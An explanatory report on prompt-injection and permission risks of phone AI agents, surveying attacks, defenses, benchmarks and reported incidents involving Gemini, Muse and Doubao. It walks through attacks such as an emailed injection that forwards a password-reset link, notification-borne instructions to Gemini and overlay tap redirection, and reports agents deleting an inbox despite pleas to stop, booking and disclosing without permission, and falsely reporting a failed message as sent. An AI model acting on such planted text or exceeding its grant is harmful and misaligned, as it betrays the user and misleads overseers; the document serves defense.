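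Gemini is the most important assistant here, but there is little public evidence about it. Anthropic's comparison includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns that Gemini's result isn't comparable because the attacks came from a competition that targeted that model. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that Gemini may show a warning, leave out suspicious content or decline to answer. It gives no success rates and doesn't discuss phone control.

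### Training the model to resist

Developers can generate injections and train a model to continue the user's task when it encounters one. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, about one-eighteenth as high. On external attacks from Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell to about a third of the earlier rate. The two tests measure different things, but a model will probably do best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

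Training a phone agent to do tasks better can also make it easier to mislead. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on phone tasks without attacks. It became better at the tasks, but the share of attacks that misled it rose from 27.9% to 46.4%. When they trained it on examples with attacks instead, the share was 33.0%, still higher than before fine-tuning. Training an agent to follow what it sees on the screen more closely may also make it more likely to follow instructions an attacker puts there.

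### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A classifier is a separate model that checks content or actions for signs of an attack. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes in many of its products. They inspect incoming content before the main model acts on it. Some products add another classifier that can block a dangerous action, so an attack has to get past both.

Filters can help a lot. Anthropic tested browser agents against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. An older set of safeguards lowered that only to 7.6%, but an improved set cut it to 1.4%.

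Simple filters did much worse on phone screens. Guo and colleagues asked a model whether each screenshot showed an authentic, unmodified app. It caught 58.7% of the attacks but also flagged 36.5% of the clean screenshots. Since most screens a phone agent sees are harmless, a filter like this would often interrupt the user. Checking authenticity also can't identify an attack posted as a review, because the app displays the review normally and the screenshot is authentic. A useful filter would have to judge the purpose of the text.

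A detector that Liu and colleagues tested has the same weakness. It flagged 98.3% of attacks that used pop-up windows but only 37.9% of those written into the app's normal text. It also flagged 10.3% of clean screens.

### Keeping a stranger's text apart from the user's instructions

A more fundamental fix would be to tell the model where each piece of text came from. Developers already train models to rank instructions by source, so that system rules override user requests, which override text on a web page. This ranking is hard to apply to a screenshot because it is a single image, and the model has to work out which words come from the app and which from a reviewer.

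Liu and colleagues propose that app developers label each interface element with its source. The agent could then treat "task complete" as reliable when Android displays it, but not when it appears in a post. They didn't test this proposal, which would require work from thousands of developers. An agent that receives only screenshots would also need another way to get the labels.

Labels also leave some cases unresolved. If a friend sends an address and the user tells the agent to have dinner delivered there, the agent is supposed to act on someone else's message. It would need to use the address but ignore a request in the same message to double the order.

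OpenAI also gives Astra a confirmation policy, which is rules for when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI measured its effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, so the results are mainly about mistakes. The policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It didn't reduce data leaks by Astra, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. The model applies these rules itself, so an injection that changes how it interprets the task could also change whether it requests confirmation.

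### When attackers adapt

A defense that stops known attacks may fail against someone who studies it and tries again. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and so it also tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through repeated attempts. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios:

| Model, with extended reasoning on | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
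|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no probes | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, no probes | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

Better training and filtering both helped, and combining them helped most, but a patient attacker still succeeded in a tenth of the scenarios. Shade had tuned its attacks on earlier models, so an attacker who targeted Opus 5 directly might do better. In other ways the test favored the attacker, who knew the scenarios in advance and faced no risk of detection.

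An attacker selling on a shopping app would get only partial feedback. The seller could easily post many versions of a product description and see which one brings in orders, but wouldn't know which visitors were agents or what their users had asked for. The platform might also remove the listings. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### How a low rate adds up

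If each hostile item has the same probability *p* of hijacking the agent, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one hijack in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The invented example above assumed 10 hostile items a year, so 10 exposures would take one year and 100 would take ten:

| Success rate per exposure | After 10 exposures | After 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark) | 2% | 18% |
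| 3.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark) | 27% | 96% |
| 23% (the most resistant model in MIRAGE) | 93% | nearly 100% |

Independence is a strong assumption, and test results suggest that it exaggerates the risk, especially over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

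The reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. A model that has resisted 90 attempts in one situation will probably resist the next ten, while attacks in a weaker situation may succeed repeatedly. The Shade results show the same effect: if Opus 5's rate of 0.56% had applied equally everywhere, 200 attempts would have broken about two-thirds of the scenarios, but Shade broke only a third. The formula can also underestimate the risk if attackers improve their wording over the years while the user keeps the same agent.

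One review containing injected instructions can reach every agent that opens the product page, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. If a million agents each read the instructions once and have a 0.2% chance of following them, the expected number of hijacked agents is 2,000, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

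## How much damage can one permitted app do?

A hijacked agent can do almost anything in a permitted app that the user could do there, except for steps that need a fingerprint, password or other proof of identity. The number of permitted apps is a poor measure of risk because the possible damage varies by app. An attacker gains almost nothing from a weather app but can use a browser, which Android also counts as one app, to open every website where the user is logged in.

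### Messengers

In a messaging app, the agent can read the user's old conversations, including what friends have told the user in confidence. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, because the app has to decrypt messages to display them. The agent can also message the user's contacts under the user's name, in chats they already trust. An attacker who steers the agent with planted instructions could ask relatives for emergency money, or send contacts the same instructions in the hope that their agents will read them.

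Messaging apps usually send a message without any further check. WhatsApp lets the sender delete a message for everyone for about two days, but the recipient may already have copied it. If the message asked a relative for money, the relative may already have paid, and would bear the loss despite never having given the agent permission to do anything.

Text-messaging apps carry an extra risk because many services send login codes by text. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao Mobile Assistant, ByteDance's phone agent. When the user asked it to forward the latest message, it copied a verification code and sent it to another contact. The test had no attacker, but someone who hijacked the agent could exploit the same behavior. They could try to log in to the user's account, wait for the service to text the user a code, and have the agent forward it.

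Some messengers also let a user link a computer to the account by typing a short code on the phone. If the agent typed a code from the attacker, the attacker could keep reading messages after the agent's session ended. A messenger can prevent this by requiring a fingerprint before linking a device.

### Email

An inbox holds years of receipts, tickets and private letters, and the search function helps an attacker find the useful ones. The agent can also delete mail and write to anyone in the world as the user. But the greatest danger is to the user's other accounts, because many websites let people choose a new password through an emailed link. For this reason Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, singles out email as particularly dangerous in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*. His company sells products in this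 area, so he has an interest in the warning, but an attack would need only four steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an email with planted instructions. On their own computer, the attacker then requests a password reset for the user's account at an online shop.
2. The shop emails a reset link to the user.
3. The agent reads the inbox, follows the planted instructions and forwards the link.
4. The attacker opens the link, chooses a new password and logs in.

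The user permitted only the email app, and the agent never left it. The attacker could still reach the user's shop account by starting a password reset from another device, because the reset email would arrive in the app the agent could use.

A second login factor, such as a code from an authenticator app, would block the last step of the attack. Banks usually require more than access to an inbox, so the attack threatens shops and social networks more than bank accounts. The user can often recover a stolen account, and most email apps keep deleted mail in the trash for some weeks, but the user can't take back a forwarded message.

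An agent can also delete a user's emails without an attacker's involvement. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her inbox. It deleted all her emails while she pleaded with it to stop, according to Gizmodo. Doubao, by contrast, refused to delete emails when Zou and colleagues tested it.

### Wallets and banking apps

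Banking apps give an agent access to the most money, but they also have the most checks. Doubao couldn't take screenshots of protected screens, which banking apps often use, and it refused to transfer money. An agent without that rule would still have to pass the bank's own checks. Banks commonly ask for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN before they pay a new recipient, and the agent could supply only the PIN, if it had learned it. Payments to saved recipients often need less proof, so a hijacked agent could more easily send an extra payment to a saved recipient, such as the user's landlord, than send money to the attacker.

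A bank's checks may limit an attacker to far less than the account balance, so the harm model should count only what the attacker could take despite those checks. A shopping app with a saved card may be an easier target than a bank app, because a single tap can place an order.

Whether the user gets the money back depends on the type of payment. Cardholders can dispute a charge, but a completed bank transfer is hard to recall, and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Using an agent can weaken the customer's position further. Neely (2026) reports in *The first agent payment was a pizza* that under Citi's new terms, anyone who lets an outside company's agent into their account bears the resulting losses, even after a hack, and that Wells Fargo holds customers liable for what their agent does until they notify the bank.

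JPMorgan Chase goes further. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let agents access customer accounts and act for customers (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). But Zou and colleagues point out that apps can't reliably tell an agent's taps from a person's. A ban may therefore do more to determine who bears losses than to prevent them.

### Browsers

Permission to use a browser amounts to permission to use many accounts. Websites keep users logged in, and the browser may fill in saved passwords, so an agent can open the user's email, shops and social networks as web pages even if the user never permitted those apps. A Computer Control grant applies to whole apps, not web addresses, so it can't limit the agent to the pages a task needs.

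Permitting a browser also increases exposure because any page can contain planted instructions. In another test by Zou and colleagues, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email, and the agent tapped a suspicious link in it. When the link didn't open, the agent copied the address, switched to the browser and pasted it there. Android's strict rule would have stopped the switch only if the user had permitted the email app without the browser.

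Each website's operator decides which actions require a check. A shop might require the password again before it changes a delivery address, while a forum might let a logged-in visitor delete years of posts without any check. Websites vary just as widely in whether the user can undo the damage.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, also works through a browser, but it runs on a virtual machine (a computer emulated in software) in Meta's cloud rather than on the user's phone, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse is therefore not a Computer Control agent, though it can do similar harm through the accounts it uses. Meta also plans to support the password manager 1Password so that Muse can use people's existing logins, PPC Land reported. Some companies, including Amazon, block Muse. They would probably find it harder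 to detect an agent in the phone's own browser, because its traffic comes from the same device as the user's.

### Five low-stakes apps against one messenger

Suppose that one user permits five apps: weather, recipes, podcasts, a bus timetable and a timer. An attacker could delete lists or change settings, and the user would need $5 worth of time to repair each app. A second user permits only a messenger. There the attacker asks 40 contacts for $200 each, and one in 20 pays, which comes to $400. As in the earlier example, both agents read 10 hostile items a year and obey 20% of them:

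- with five low-stakes apps, 10 × 0.2 × $25 = $50 a year
- with one messenger, 10 × 0.2 × $400 = $800 a year

The user with one permitted app has an expected harm of $800, sixteen times the other user's $50. To bring that down to $50, the agent's maker would have to lower the attack success rate in the messenger from 20% to 1.25%.

These numbers are invented, but the actual gap could easily be wider. A timer displays no text from strangers, so the five apps would expose the agent to far fewer attacks. The figures also leave out the disclosure of private conversations, which has no obvious price. Attack success rates seem to differ less between apps. In the MIRAGE tests, the rate was about the same on Spotify as on WhatsApp, although a hijacked messaging app is far more dangerous than a hijacked music player.

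The number of apps still matters when they are alike. Five shopping apps with saved cards expose more money than one, and each added app can only increase the agent's reach. But removing a messaging app reduces risk more than removing a timer. Zou and colleagues observed that Doubao had stopped working with some high-stakes apps, such as banking and instant messaging. This restriction made the agent safer but less useful.

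### Purchases without an attacker

An agent can misuse a permitted app by mistake. In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by the company's Muse agent (published in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*). One employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others reported that it had made up prices for products they bought, which cost them money.

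Another employee reported that Muse had accidentally signed him up for premium dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió* (2026) credits this detail to Ars Technica. If nobody had noticed, the difference would have been $8,256 a year.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that the company tests Muse extensively and that the agent can access other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant. He also said that the model had made up many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts, and that Meta had already dealt with these hallucinations. According to Infobae, Meta also told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

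The public product could make fewer such mistakes because it is a different version. Hallucinations don't explain the Airbnb booking, which the employee says was a real transaction. Meta says Muse needs the user's approval before it completes a purchase, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). If so, either the approval step failed in the employee's version or the agent took something the employee had said as approval.

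Narrow permissions wouldn't have prevented the booking. An agent limited to the Airbnb app can still reserve the wrong stay, and the host's cancellation policy applies whether the user or the agent made the reservation.

Muse's terms hold users responsible for what it does. Media Drum World reports that the UK competition regulator made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care", but that it is still unclear whether the usual card protections cover purchases through an AI platform. Some of Muse's payments go through Link, whose purchase protection includes a refund guarantee of up to £1,000. An insurer decides which claims qualify. PPC Land noted that Link's protection limits were in pounds, although the payment feature had launched only in the United States.

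Employee posts can't show how often such mistakes happen, and there is little purchase data. According to Neely, Uber told investors that third-party agents accounted for four rides and about 500 food orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million in total. That count may leave out agents that tap through the app as the user would.

### Limits finer than the app

An agent that orders dinner needs only a few of a food app's functions, a small amount of money and one delivery address. Six kinds of limit could bring its powers closer to that:

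| Limit | On phones today? | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for single functions | Yes, where developers offer AppFunctions | Misuse the functions on offer |
| Read-only access | Only through functions that just return data; a Computer Control session includes taps and typing | Pass secrets on through another permitted app |
| Recipient list | Not in Computer Control, which limits apps and not contacts | Send harmful messages to people on the list |
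| Spending cap | Yes, with a prepaid card; caps enforced by the user's bank are at the pilot stage | Waste money up to the cap |
| Confirmation before purchase | Yes, Gemini is supposed to ask | Anything that isn't a purchase |
| Handover for payment | Yes, but the assistant decides when to use it | Anything before the payment page |

The developer's design determines how much a function limits the agent. A function that searches photos can't delete them, but one that sends any text to any contact leaves most of the messenger's risk in place. Read-only access to email would stop the agent from forwarding a password-reset link from the email app, but the agent could still paste the link into a permitted messenger. A list of approved recipients would stop the agent from sending secrets to a stranger, unless the attacker had taken over the account of someone on the list.

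Spending caps have the firmest enforcement. In a UK trial, an AI agent bought pizza from Papa Johns and paid from the customer's Lloyds Bank account. The payment method is a standing permission to collect varying amounts, according to Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026). The customer sets the limits once in the banking app and can cancel the permission at any time. According to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*, the bank checks every payment against those limits and declines any that exceed them, and the agent never receives a password.

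A $250 monthly cap of this kind would have blocked the $888 insurance payment no matter how the agent had misread the page, but it would have let through an unwanted $200 policy.

The agent in the trial belonged to Papa Johns, not the customer, as Neely points out, so the trial didn't test an agent that operates many shops' apps for a buyer. A common standard may take time, because Visa, Mastercard and American Express are promoting rival schemes for agent payments, according to Forkast. Until then, a user can save a prepaid card with a small balance in the shopping app.

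Confirmation and handover protect against different mistakes. With a confirmation, the user approves and the agent then presses the button. If the agent describes the order in its own words, it may make up the price that the user approves, as Muse reportedly did. Doubao made a related mistake in a test on a phone without a SIM card. It reported that it had sent a text message, although the screen showed that the message had failed.

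A handover avoids this problem because the user sees the app's own payment page and presses the button there. In Singh's trials, Gemini left this last step to the user. The payment company GoCardless similarly lets a payer chat with an AI agent but confirm the payment on GoCardless' own checkout page. It began collecting real donations this way for the charity Trussell in September 2026, according to its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026).

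### An operating system with a check on each action

Zou and colleagues argue that limits on a screen-operating agent will never be fine enough, and designed a replacement called Aura. One of their attacks on Doubao, which runs apps on a virtual display much as Computer Control does, illustrates the problem. A malicious app with overlay and accessibility permissions waited for the agent to open Gmail there, then drew a fake "Network Lag" notice that appeared only on the virtual display. The agent tapped its "Refresh" button, and the malicious app could redirect that tap to a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription. So a virtual display didn't keep out overlays on at least one commercial agent. The researchers didn't test this attack on Computer Control.

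In Aura, agents exchange structured data instead of operating the screen. A system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but it can't operate apps. Each app has its own agent, which receives only the information it needs for its part of the task. A protected component of the operating system, the Agent Kernel, controls all communication between the agents.

The kernel holds a signed list of the permissions each app's agent may ever request and the servers it may contact. It also labels all data from apps and websites as untrusted. The kernel pauses the task before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a settings change or a transfer of data to a server. If the action would include untrusted data, the user has to approve it. A model also compares the action with the user's original request and can trigger a confirmation prompt. In the email attack above, the reset link would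 carry the untrusted label, so the kernel should stop the agent from forwarding it.

The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from an existing benchmark, MobileSafetyBench:

| | Aura | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) |
| High-risk tasks in which the agent did the harmful thing | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) |
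| Average time per task | 69 seconds | 441 seconds | 513 seconds |

Even with its checks, Aura completed more harmless tasks than either version of Doubao. The checks caused one of its two failures, when the model that compares actions with requests misclassified a harmless action as dangerous and blocked it. In the other, the system agent repeated the same call until time ran out.

However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the checks. Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock versions of app functions, and its agents used Gemini 3 Flash. Doubao used a different model and had to navigate visual interfaces. Measuring the effect of the checks would require running Aura with and without them. On a real phone, the larger drawback might be that Aura couldn't do tasks in apps whose developers hadn't built an agent for the system.

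The security result is also weaker evidence about hijacking than it seems, because only 10 of the 45 high-risk tasks involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Aura's advantage came from the other tasks, where the request or the content was itself harmful, such as a request to comment on a post containing hate speech.

### What a purchase confirmation misses

A check that covers only payments will miss a disclosed message, a deleted file, a changed password or a promise made in the user's name. In late September 2026, the YouTuber Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars, and Muse was answering buyers for him. By his account, it accepted a low offer, gave a buyer his home address and arranged a pickup without asking him.

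NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account. The screenshots don't show why Muse did this.

*Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb, who was selling a keyboard, said a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup. He said he had expected another request for approval before anyone came. Neither a purchase confirmation nor a spending cap would have helped, since Robb wasn't buying anything. He couldn't undo the disclosure of his address, even though he could list the keyboard again.

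The confirmation policy that OpenAI tested on GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap: it reduced unauthorized transactions but not data leaks. Payments are easier to catch because they usually go through a recognizable page with a price and a button, while a disclosure can look like any other message. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, the user asked Doubao to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note not to include the passcode in the message. Doubao sent the passcode anyway. Aura blocked the message because its kernel compared the text with the note.

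Without such a comparison, the user would have to approve every outgoing message after seeing its recipient and full text. An agent that answers thirty messages a day would need thirty approvals, and each one protects the user only if they read the message.

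## Can a narrow grant reach apps the user did not choose?

A narrow grant can reach apps the user never chose, because apps pass text and links to each other and to the phone. An agent that can't open a messenger may still read new messages, since Android displays them in notifications. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Meta's agent Muse could read messages from the encrypted messenger Signal this way, even if the user had never connected Signal to Muse.

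Information and actions can cross between apps in four main ways:

- A notification shows text from one app to any program that may read notifications.
- A link in one app can open another app.
- An agent's memory can carry something from one app into later work in another.
- In a session with several permitted apps, the agent can copy text from one to the next.

### How Muse read Signal messages

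In an internal post that Reuters reviewed, a Meta employee who used Muse on her own phone wrote that it had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, though she was sure she hadn't given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications, according to The Straits Times' version of the Reuters report.

Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three systems:

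| System | Result | Permissions Muse used |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages | Notification access |
| Mac | Muse read the messages | Accessibility and screenshots |
| iPhone | Attempts blocked | – |

Meta offers a tool called Connector for linking apps to Muse. On Android and the Mac, Muse bypassed Connector and used permissions from its initial setup. On the Mac, it went to Signal, captured the conversations on the screen and extracted their text, as Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*. Muse didn't have to break Signal's encryption on either system.

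The Mac result is unsurprising for an agent that controls the whole computer. The Android result matters more for narrow permissions, because Muse needed no accessibility permission there. A user who had refused that permission to keep the agent out of other apps would have been just as exposed.

Notification access still reveals less than an accessibility service does. It shows messages as they arrive, not years of old conversations, and users can hide the message text in notifications. The tests don't show how often Muse reads such messages on its own, because the testers, unlike the employee, asked it to.

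Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Google similarly said that people "must deliberately grant permissions" before an app can read Android notifications. But a user can deliberately grant a permission without realizing how much it covers. Google and Apple told Reuters that they were considering changes to give people more control over what they authorize.

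### Notifications as a way in for attackers

Notifications also let strangers send text to an agent. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the security company's researcher Or Yair used notifications to attack Google's Gemini. Google had already strengthened its defenses after he attacked Gemini through calendar invitations.

On Android, a Gemini feature called Utilities can read notifications and reply to them. Yair found that when a user asked the voice assistant to read notifications, Gemini could treat the text of a message as instructions. An attacker could send those instructions in a WhatsApp message, a text message or anything else that produced a notification, without needing a malicious app on the phone.

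Yair demonstrated several results:

- Gemini announced a fake message from one of the user's real contacts. The attacker didn't need to know any names, because Gemini could take one from another notification.
- It operated connected windows through Google Home, and the same method could reach lights and boilers.
- It opened the Zoom app and joined a meeting, which streamed the user's video to the attacker.
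- It saved a false fact in its long-term memory.
- It scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm.

For the actions beyond the fake message, Gemini's confirmation check accepted the user's "yes" although the user didn't understand what they were approving.

SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on August 17, 2025. On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it. SafeBreach published the research in June 2026. According to The Hacker News, there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

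SafeBreach attacked the voice assistant, not Gemini's app automation on a virtual display, so the research doesn't show that a notification can take over a Computer Control session. But someone who uses both features could limit app automation to Uber and a grocery app while letting Gemini read every notification. Gemini as a whole can then reach more than those two apps, because the list of permitted apps limits only the automation.

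In the harm model, notification access mainly raises exposure. The agent with two permitted apps in the earlier example read 10 hostile items a year, for an expected harm of $400. If notifications added 15 more, the expected harm would rise to 25 × 0.2 × $200 = $1,000 a year, even though the agent still couldn't open a third app. This figure doesn't account for the private messages the agent would also read.

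Google's classifier reduces the attack success rate, but a new attack may get past it, as Yair's got past the defenses Google built after the calendar attack. Users can remove the exposure altogether by disconnecting Utilities in Gemini's settings or turning off the Google app's notification permission, as The Hacker News explains. Gemini then can't read their messages aloud, a feature most useful to people who can't look at their phone, such as drivers.

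### Links that open another app

Phones are built to let one app open another. Tapping an address in a message opens a map app, and tapping a meeting link opens a video app. An agent that follows a link can therefore end up in an app its task didn't require.

In the Zoom demonstration, Gemini checked the web address against Google's database of dangerous websites. The address passed, then redirected the phone to Zoom, and Gemini followed the redirect without user confirmation. Such a check can't prevent this kind of harm because Zoom isn't a dangerous website, and the danger came from joining the attacker's meeting with the camera on.

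Under Computer Control's strict rule, Android should refuse to open Zoom on the virtual display unless the user has permitted it. This conclusion comes from reading the code, not from testing with links. The older rule would let Zoom open.

Even under the strict rule, the agent can open some links. Many apps show web pages in a built-in browser, and Android treats those pages as part of the app. The user usually isn't logged in to other websites there, so the agent can do less than in the phone's main browser. But some links take effect as soon as anyone opens them, such as those that confirm an email address or accept an invitation. By opening one, an agent in a permitted app could change something in an account the user hadn't permitted it to use.

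The strict rule also blocks useful links between apps. If a food app sends the user to a separate payment app to approve an order, the agent can't continue unless the user has also permitted the payment app or takes over. Each app the user permits to avoid such interruptions widens the agent's access.

### Memory that outlasts a session

An agent with long-term memory can carry information from one app to another months later. Suppose it learns about a user's illness while answering messages in March and saves this as a useful fact. In June, it mentions the illness while asking a seller about a mattress. The agent used only permitted apps both times, and no link or notification connected the two apps.

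An attack can also persist in Gemini's memory. In SafeBreach's demonstration, Gemini permanently saved the user's name as "Danny". That is harmless, but a false delivery address or a preference for a certain seller could cost the user money. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so a message received on the phone could affect what Gemini does on a tablet, computer or smart speaker. Yair's earlier calendar attack had failed to achieve this. He didn't test whether a planted memory would influence Gemini's app automation.

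Android can close a session and remove its virtual display, but neither that nor removing an app from the permitted list erases what an assistant has saved in an online account. An agent's maker could reduce the problem by keeping a separate memory for each app, or by showing the user where each saved fact came from. Separate memories would make the agent less helpful, since people may want it to account for a food allergy mentioned in one app when it orders dinner in another.

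Data could also cross between users. One Meta employee reported that Muse, in a chat about fishing weather, gave him balances for a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the figures belonged to someone else. Meta said many such messages were hallucinations, and Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had made up the balances. If they were real, the leak probably happened on Meta's servers, where a permission on his phone would have had no effect.

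### Two permitted apps can leak more than either alone

Computer Control allows up to six target apps in a session. The user has chosen all of them, but may not have thought about what could pass between them.

Suppose a user keeps a grocery list in a notes app and asks the agent to buy everything on it. The notes app also holds the code for the front door. In the shopping app, a seller has put an instruction in a product description telling the agent to look up the door code and send it through the shop's chat. The agent returns to the notes app, copies the code and sends it to the seller.

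The attack required hostile text, a secret and a way to send the secret out. The shopping app exposed the agent to the seller's text and let it send messages, while the notes app contained the code, so the attack would have failed if the agent had had access to only one of them.

The number of possible routes grows faster than the number of apps. If text can travel in either direction between any two of *n* apps, there are *n*(*n* − 1) direct routes, so two apps have 2 and six have 30. Most are useless to an attacker. A timer, for example, has no secrets and can't send messages. But a user who approves apps one at a time is unlikely to consider the combinations.

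In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, an attack led a phone agent from a notes app into an email app, which is some evidence for this risk. The agent wasn't under a scoped grant, but a grant that included both apps wouldn't have prevented the move.

Running the apps in separate sessions would help only if the agent forgot the seller's text in between. It would also make the task harder, because the grocery list has to get from the notes app to the shop. The user wants the agent to carry over "milk" but not the door code, and a permission for whole apps can't distinguish the two. Aura's labels on untrusted data come closer to doing so.

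### Signal's restrictions

On November 20, two days after the Reuters report, Signal announced that it would restrict AI assistants that read the screen. Its president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), wrote in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that such assistants were "an existential threat to Signal". She objected mainly to those that Apple and Google build into their systems, which can read whatever the user is looking at. This screen reading is separate from Gemini's app automation, so leaving Signal off the list of permitted apps wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

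On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots and screen recordings inside the app. On Android, Signal turns on its "Screen security" setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* (It's FOSS) explains that Signal relies on detection because Android differs between manufacturers, so some phones get no protection.

The restrictions are on by default, which Klosowski (2026) welcomed in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Users who need a screenshot can turn the protection off, and on iPhones they can pause it for 10 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*.

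However, the restrictions wouldn't have stopped Muse on Android. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that they don't prevent other companies' agents from reading notifications or searching through files. And if one participant in a conversation has turned the restrictions off and has an assistant reading the screen, the assistant can see what everyone else wrote.

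The update doesn't protect Macs, where Signal says it can't reliably block screenshots. Signal advises Mac users to add it to Apple's list of "Excluded Apps", which keeps Siri, but not Muse, from accessing their messages.

### Apple's new permissions for the Mac

Apple had already announced on October 2 that Mac apps would need "very explicit user action" to get access to everything on the disk, and gave AI agents as a reason, according to Voorhees in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*.

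Previously, a single macOS permission let an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. In a test version of macOS 27.3 that appeared on November 16, Apple split it into "Accessibility", meant for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override", meant for agents and other automation tools. With the override permission, a user could let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Users can also require the app to ask every time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

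This brings the Mac closer to a scoped grant. But the new rules apply only to new requests, and existing permissions remain valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Someone who had already given Muse broad access would keep exposing their messages until they changed the setting. Reuters therefore overstated the change when it reported that the update "effectively closed" the route Muse had used to read Signal on the Mac. The update was also still in testing, with a public release expected in December.

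New users can still grant everything. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, tried the new settings and found a button that lets an app control the entire Mac, and a separate Accessibility setting that still allows apps to "control apps as if they were you". An app without full access to the disk could also get some of the same data by controlling another app that had full access.

Some users will find the new controls annoying. According to Help Net Security, several early testers said they couldn't dismiss the menu bar indicator, and one wanted an option to hide it, especially for apps that already had permission, such as window managers. The German site ifun.de reports in *macOS 27.3* that people can turn off the new warnings with a typed command, but they then lose some of the new controls.

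### A flag that keeps agents out

Signal wants operating systems to let developers set a flag that excludes their app from AI access. Whittaker's proposal covers screen reading, files, notifications and the other ways software can get an app's data. She told Reuters that AI companies should honor the flag and operating systems should enforce it.

If Android had enforced the flag by withholding Signal's notifications from agents, Muse couldn't have read them, whatever permissions its users had granted. The protection would depend on each agent's maker choosing to respect the flag if Android only published it.

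But Android would have to know which programs are agents. Smartwatch apps also need to read notifications, and some now include an AI assistant. Screen readers have to work in Signal, or blind people couldn't use it. A flag that shut out every accessibility service would harm blind users more than attackers, so Android would need a reliable way to tell assistive tools from agents that use the same permission.

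The flag would also let developers overrule users. Signal has a good argument for this, because conversations include messages from other people who haven't agreed to let an agent read them. The argument is weaker for a shop that wants to keep customers from comparing its prices. A system could allow an agent into an app only when both the developer and the user agree.

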